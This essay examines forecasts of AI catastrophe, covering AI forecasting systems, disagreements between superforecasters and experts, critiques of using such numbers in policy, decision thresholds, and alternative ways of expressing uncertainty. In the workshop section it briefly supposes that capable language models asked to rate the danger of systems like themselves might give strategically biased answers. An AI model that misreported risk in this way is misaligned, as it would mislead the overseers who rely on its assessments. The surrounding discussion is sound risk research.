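The institute now uses such systems for questions that will take decades to resolve. The four-model forecast of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 came from its Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which uses the highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capabilities. At the launch in September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, along with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with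 a short explanation. The medians at the launch were:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

AIRO repeats the exercise every week, which may be why Tim Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050. AIRO's estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the expert panel's medians. Its 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the AI experts' 12% in the tournament and nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. So machines that match superforecasters on ordinary questions give an estimate closer to the experts' on this one. But their inputs also include published writing about AI risk, and nobody has tested whether their skill extends to unprecedented events decades away.

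### Conditional questions

AIRO also measures how the models' risk estimates depend on AI progress. Each model predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months later, then estimates the risks again assuming faster or slower progress than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score that it had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. That would raise the estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

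The law of total probability and the chain rule both depend on conditional estimates like this. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year before his article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions.

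An AI system could ignore the condition in a conditional question and still give good overall forecasts. For example, an expert might put the risk at 2% if today's alignment methods work on superintelligence and 30% if they don't, and consider the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate would be 16%. A system that ignored the condition might answer 16% in both cases, which gives the same overall estimate. It would score the same as her on every question without a condition, and its answers would satisfy the law of total probability, but it would be useless to anyone deciding how much to spend on alignment research.

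Using the first stage's probability for every stage in a chain gives the wrong total. In a simple model of Donald Trump's nomination, he had a 6% chance of passing all six stages, but a system that used the first stage's 49.5% for each one would get 1.5%.

Policy questions are harder still, because they are about causes. A catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where governments halt AI development only because governments would wait for a frightening accident before ordering a halt. The halt itself might still reduce the risk. Alexander suggests that an AI forecaster could separate the halt's effect from what prompted it by estimating many combinations of circumstances, such as a halt with and without an earlier accident, which would be too much work for people. The institute is testing this kind of forecast in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved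 game, change one thing and see what happens. They can't rerun the history of AI, but the game should at least show whether a system can distinguish correlation from causation.

### Progress and catastrophe

People who think the risk is high often doubt superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction because of their poor record on AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning an Olympiad gold medal, which it did three years later. Others reply that winning a medal and causing extinction are different events, and that a forecaster can be wrong about one and right about the other.

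The superforecasters' own answers show how much their expectations about progress matter. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares the medians with the same people's earlier estimates for AI:

| | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 |
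|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

A superforecaster who learned that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070 should therefore raise her estimate more than fourfold, though some of the rise may be because the later question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. The experts should raise their estimates too. The ratio between the groups would fall from about nine to six, but the gap would grow from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Faster progress makes the superforecasters' overall estimates too low by their own standards, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

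The misses could also be evidence of a flawed way of forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. If this assumption produced both the 2.3% and the 0.38%, its failure in the first case is a reason to doubt it in the second. The four AI results in the 2025 scoring give a rough idea of how strong that reason is. If the results are treated as independent, multiplying each group's probabilities makes the four together about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If all four reflect a single surprise, the ratio is closer to three.

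A reader who trusted superforecasters and experts equally on extinction would average their estimates of 0.38% and 3% to get about 1.7%. A Bayes factor of three in the experts' favor would raise her estimate to 2.3%, and a factor of 65 would raise it to just under 3%. Even the strongest version of the argument from track records less than doubles her estimate, because the experts' figure already accounted for most of the average. A reader who had trusted only the superforecasters would have to revise her estimate much more.

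This calculation assumes that people who are better at predicting test scores are also better at predicting extinction, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In the collaboration, progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux, and the sceptics kept their low estimates while expecting powerful AI this century. They disagreed with the worried group about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. An AI winning an Olympiad medal is weak evidence on any of these questions. The small economic effects so far also show that AI can pass tests years earlier than expected without changing the world as quickly.

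However, nearly everyone's estimate of catastrophe depends on when powerful AI arrives. The expert panel's estimates are several times higher for rapid progress than for slow. The misses on progress are therefore a good reason to shift low estimates to earlier dates. If the superforecasters were wrong only about the timetable, and what they expected by 2100 will happen by 2050, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 should be 2.13% instead of 0.73%, and their estimate of extinction should be 0.38% instead of 0.03%. Raising these estimates to the experts' 5% and 1.1% also requires a reason to think that the superforecasters misjudged what powerful AI would do once it existed.

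## Whether these estimates should guide decisions

For an AI catastrophe by 2050, a government could choose between medians of 0.73% from superforecasters, 2% from the expert panel and 6% from AI forecasters. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that it should use no such numbers. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own planning. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the strength of the numbers. Their argument has five premises:

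1. A government that imposes costly restrictions has to justify them to people who doubt the danger.
2. A probability can justify them only if it comes from past frequencies, from a theory or from a forecaster's judgement.
3. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI to supply a frequency.
4. No theory of AI and society is good enough to supply a probability.
5. Forecasters' judgements differ enormously, and nobody can check whose are accurate.

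### Testing the premises

The first premise is a political principle, which Narayanan and Kapoor apply to a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and run. The companies and users who would lose from a ban could reasonably ask for a stronger justification than a forecaster's hunch. But people exposed to the danger could also demand a justification for leaving the models unrestricted, so the principle doesn't clearly favour either side.

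The third premise is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, and insurers can tolerate that. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these reveals much about whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

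Defenders of forecasting reply that people can make useful forecasts without closely comparable past events. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example shows that a forecast can be useful without a close precedent. But it is only one success, and wars are much more common than extinctions, so it doesn't show that forecasts of extinction are useful.

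The fourth premise seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, where scientists can count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would darken the sky. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Still, an argument in stages like Carlsmith's lets a doubter say which stage she rejects.

To support the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%. They argue that track records can't settle the disagreement because overestimates of rare risks are "empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that each would have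 to make about 100 million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score.

That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that few of those questions are about rare events. If both answered the same questions about events with true probabilities below 1%, 1,500 questions would be enough for the better forecaster to score higher about 95% of the time. Overestimates of rare risks can therefore be detected in principle, though a good record on lightning deaths may be little evidence that a forecaster's estimates of AI risk are accurate.

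### Doubt in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions are likely to increase existential risk.

One reader asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. This is a good objection because the claim that "restrictions are likely to increase existential risk" is also an estimate about an unprecedented event, with no frequencies or established theory behind it. If unreliable estimates can't justify a restriction, they can't show that it would do harm either. The reader added that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also work well if the risk is high.

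Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. This rule determines who has to persuade whom, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the danger. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) writes that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they are confident that it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. Doubts about the estimates don't support the first position, since someone who distrusts all the numbers has no grounds for confidence in a very low one.

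Another reader of the essay pointed out that policy depends on what an intervention would change. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, they might put the risk of an impact near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. A low estimate of AI risk may likewise assume that governments will take precautions. Before using such an estimate to argue against a precaution, an official should find out whether it already assumes that precaution.

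### The probability at which a precaution pays

An official may not need a precise estimate. She can first work out how high the risk would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost, then ask whether the actual risk is clearly above or below that level. If a precaution costs c, removes a fraction r of the risk, and would prevent a loss of L if it averted the catastrophe, it pays when the probability p of catastrophe satisfies

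p > c / (r × L)

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and a government values each life at $1 million. L is then $800 trillion. The costs and effects in this table are invented too:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of new AI systems | $200 billion | 5% | 0.5% |
| A long pause in AI development | $20 trillion | 50% | 5% |

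All three medians for 2050 are above 0.5%, so on these assumptions superforecasters, the expert panel and AI forecasters should all support testing. Only the AI forecasters' median of 6% would justify the pause.

An official should set the thresholds at which the decision would change before refining the estimate. If the only thresholds are 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate is between them, refining the estimate can't change the decision. If a threshold falls inside the plausible range, the official can divide the question into parts, study the ones that could move the estimate across the threshold, and stop when more study is no longer worthwhile.

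The other inputs also depend on judgement. If testing removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold for testing would be 2.5%, and the estimates from the superforecasters and the panel would no longer justify it. If the government valued a life at $10 million, the threshold for the pause would fall to 0.5%, and all three groups' estimates would justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, r is negative and no level of risk can justify them. Much of their disagreement with advocates of a pause is therefore about r, and a better estimate of p wouldn't resolve it.

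The government can also use the formula to rank precautions without any estimate of p. In the table, testing removes ten times as much risk per dollar as the pause, whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%. The government needs p to decide how far down the ranking to go.

Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since removing a thousandth of the existing risk would save far fewer. The calculation does not include p, but judging whether mathematicians could achieve this reduction still requires some idea of p. A reduction of 0.1 points removes a tenth of the risk if p is 1%, but only one part in 200 if p is 20%.

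### When the possible harm is enormous

The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He criticises an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings about existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that its editors would have needed to be extremely confident to dismiss such a large danger, and that they couldn't have had the expertise to justify that confidence.

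The formula supports his principle, because doubling L halves the threshold. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as the catastrophe in the example, which lowers the thresholds to 0.05% for testing and 0.5% for a pause, even without counting future generations. But worse disasters are usually less likely. The larger harm also doesn't settle the disagreement, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI by 2050 a median probability of 0.03%, which is below both new thresholds, while the AI experts' median of 1.1% is above both.

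Price uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to show what can happen when managers overrule experts. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. He argues that AI should be much safer than that, and suggests the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

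This limit is hard to apply to AI. A flight is a natural unit for counting risk, but AI has no obvious equivalent, and a limit of 1 in 10 million per year would be very different from the same limit per model. No safety argument could plausibly show that the limit had been met, because the chance of a flaw in the argument would be much greater than 1 in 10 million. Taken literally, the limit would rule out advanced AI whatever the test results.

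Price considers the objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that his principle would let anyone block anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". That reply works only for someone who gives those probabilities some weight, which Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to do. His principle best supports cheap responses such as research. An expensive precaution may carry large dangers of its own, and the same low bar for taking a danger seriously applies to those.

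### A range instead of a number

Some people would rather say "between 2% and 30%" than give a single figure. An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities with no weights attached to its values. Without weights, the range has no average, whereas the expert who thinks 2% and 30% are equally likely has an average of 16%.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make a similar recommendation in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which adapts a method engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors trace how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Because AI has too little history for precise probabilities, they place each risk in a broad band, such as one covering a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice.

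A range is enough for some decisions. If the range is 2% to 30%, a precaution justified by any risk above 0.5% is worth taking, and one justified only by a risk above 40% isn't. The range doesn't settle whether to take a precaution justified only by a risk above 10%, so the government needs a further rule. If it chooses the option with the least bad worst case, it will act as if the risk were 30%. If it keeps its present policy unless every value in the range favours a change, it will act as if the risk were 2%. Averaging the values would bring back the single number that the range was meant to avoid.

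New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't turns a range of 1% to 20% into one of about 4% to 50%. Someone who claims complete ignorance and gives a range of 0% to 100% can't learn from such evidence, because quadrupling the odds leaves probabilities of 0% and 100% unchanged. To learn anything, she has to rule out some values at the start, which also takes judgement.

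### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that officials ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, in addition to the usual question of how likely it is.

He illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief in a star is the share of sides known to have one, or 1/6. The plausibility of a star is the share that could have one, including the three unseen sides, or 4/6. Someone who judged only from the sides they had seen would give a probability of 1/3.

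Belief and plausibility come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is the first number, and its plausibility is the first plus the third. Unlike a probability, a 20% belief in catastrophe doesn't imply an 80% belief in safety. Similarly, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the 20% chance that she is unreliable is no evidence that he is innocent.

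Lohn combines two imaginary experts who assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If both remainders represent ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is the chance that at least one expert's evidence is good, or 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. The plausibility is 100%, because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 are both evidence of safety, agreement on catastrophe gets 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and agreement on safety gets 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's supports safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%.

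A third possibility is that each expert is only 30% reliable. Each certainty then falls to 30% of its original value and the rest becomes ignorance, so the expert who put the risk at 15% is now 4.5% certain of catastrophe and 25.5% certain of safety.

| What the experts' figures mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is evidence of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
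| The remainder is evidence of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The differences grow with the size of the panel. The four experts from the discussion of pooling gave 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. If the rest of each expert's probability represents ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is 55%, and even the 0.1% estimate raises it slightly. If the rest represents evidence of safety, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of about one in a million. Both calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence, which experts on AI mostly don't.

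An analyst therefore can't calculate belief and plausibility from probabilities that experts have already published, and has to ask them about their evidence. The answers could show what the experts disagree about. In Lohn's example, sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% and worried experts who put it at 25% both have a belief of 0.05% in catastrophe. The sceptics are 49.95% certain of safety and the worried group only 0.15%, so the two groups disagree only about how strong the evidence for safety is.

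That example converts the three numbers into a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the certainties of catastrophe and safety. For the worried group this is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. If they instead divided their ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety, their probability would be about 50%. The evidence doesn't determine which method is right. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that officials should be as sceptical of experts' beliefs and plausibilities as of their probabilities. His main aim is clearer communication.

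### Pearl's coins

Pearl objected to Dempster–Shafer theory in his 1987 paper, using the example of a defective machine that makes coins. 49% of the coins have two heads, 49% have two tails, and the other 2% are ordinary. A coin from this machine has a 50% probability of landing heads, but most people would feel much less sure of that figure than of the same figure for a coin from their pocket.

The theory doesn't capture this difference. Since the proportions are known exactly, there is no ignorance in Lohn's sense, and belief and plausibility are both 50% for either coin. If the machine's coin then lands tails once and heads once, it must be one of the ordinary ones. People become confident in the 50%, but belief and plausibility don't change. Pearl's own measure is based on how far an estimate would move if the person learned more, and it falls from a standard deviation of about 49 percentage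 points before the two tosses to zero after them.

The same thing can happen with AI. The expert who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, depending on whether today's alignment methods work on superintelligence, has assigned a probability to every case. Her belief and plausibility are therefore both 16%, the same as for a colleague who is certain the risk is 16%. Lohn's questions show how much of an expert's figure rests on evidence but not what would change it, so an official would have to ask about that separately.

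### What the 2026 workshop left open

Better methods of questioning experts might make the estimates more reliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Lohn, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model catastrophic misuse of AI and some kinds of loss of control.

The participants didn't settle who should supply the probabilities. Specialists in fields such as cybersecurity give the most valid judgements, but few of them also know enough about AI. Superforecasters might do as well on some questions, though it is unclear whether they could estimate something as technical as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Researchers have also asked language models to act as experts. Some of their estimates closely match human ones, but nobody has shown that the models' estimates are accurate. The models would also be assessing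 the danger of systems like themselves, and more capable ones might give strategically biased answers.

The workshop also did not solve the problem of validation. Researchers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a catastrophe model without the disasters it is meant to help prevent. They suggest testing parts of a model. For example, an experiment could measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system's help, and researchers could compare the result with the model's assumption.

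They also argue that a model may be good enough for one decision and not for another. Two models could give different estimates of the expected damage from AI but rank the precautions in the same order, which would be enough to decide what to do first. A model that covers only some of the ways things could go wrong gives a lower bound on the risk, which can help compare precautions but can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

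### What a bare percentage suggests

Critics during the September 2026 dispute mostly worried about how the public hears these numbers. Shendruk complained that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific", and Wright (2026) made the same complaint in his title, *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the resignation post that started the dispute drew over 110 million views, so most people who saw the figure had probably never heard of p(doom).

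Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* best explains why a figure such as a 15% chance of extinction misleads people. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the same records. No records or tested model support the 15% figure, though it sounds like the same kind of statement as Graunt's.

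That criticism is correct. A speaker who gives a general audience a bare percentage should expect people to assume it came from a method that doesn't exist. Gold wants AI researchers to keep warning people but leave out the numbers.

However, replacing a number with a word such as "serious" or "negligible", or with Christiano's "meaningful risk", only conceals the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor use Lina Khan's estimate of 15% to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of Khan's. But if Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she put the chance of disaster at about one in seven.

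Governments can also act on a guess without stating it. Cosmos Institute observes that they prepare for pandemics without a headline probability, by funding several approaches at once, preferring cheap and reversible measures, and waiting for results before spending more. They could sensibly treat AI the same way, but they would still have to decide how much to spend. A government that accepted the invented costs and benefits of testing and still refused to pay for it would be acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, and unless it said so, nobody could ask why it thought the risk was that low.

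Experts can answer most of the critics' complaint by saying where their numbers come from, as Narayanan and Kapoor already ask forecasters to do. The explanation can fit in a social media post. An expert might write, "I'd put the risk above 10%. That's my own judgement, not the result of a model, and many good forecasters give far lower numbers. I'd halve my estimate if we could reliably detect hidden goals in AI systems."
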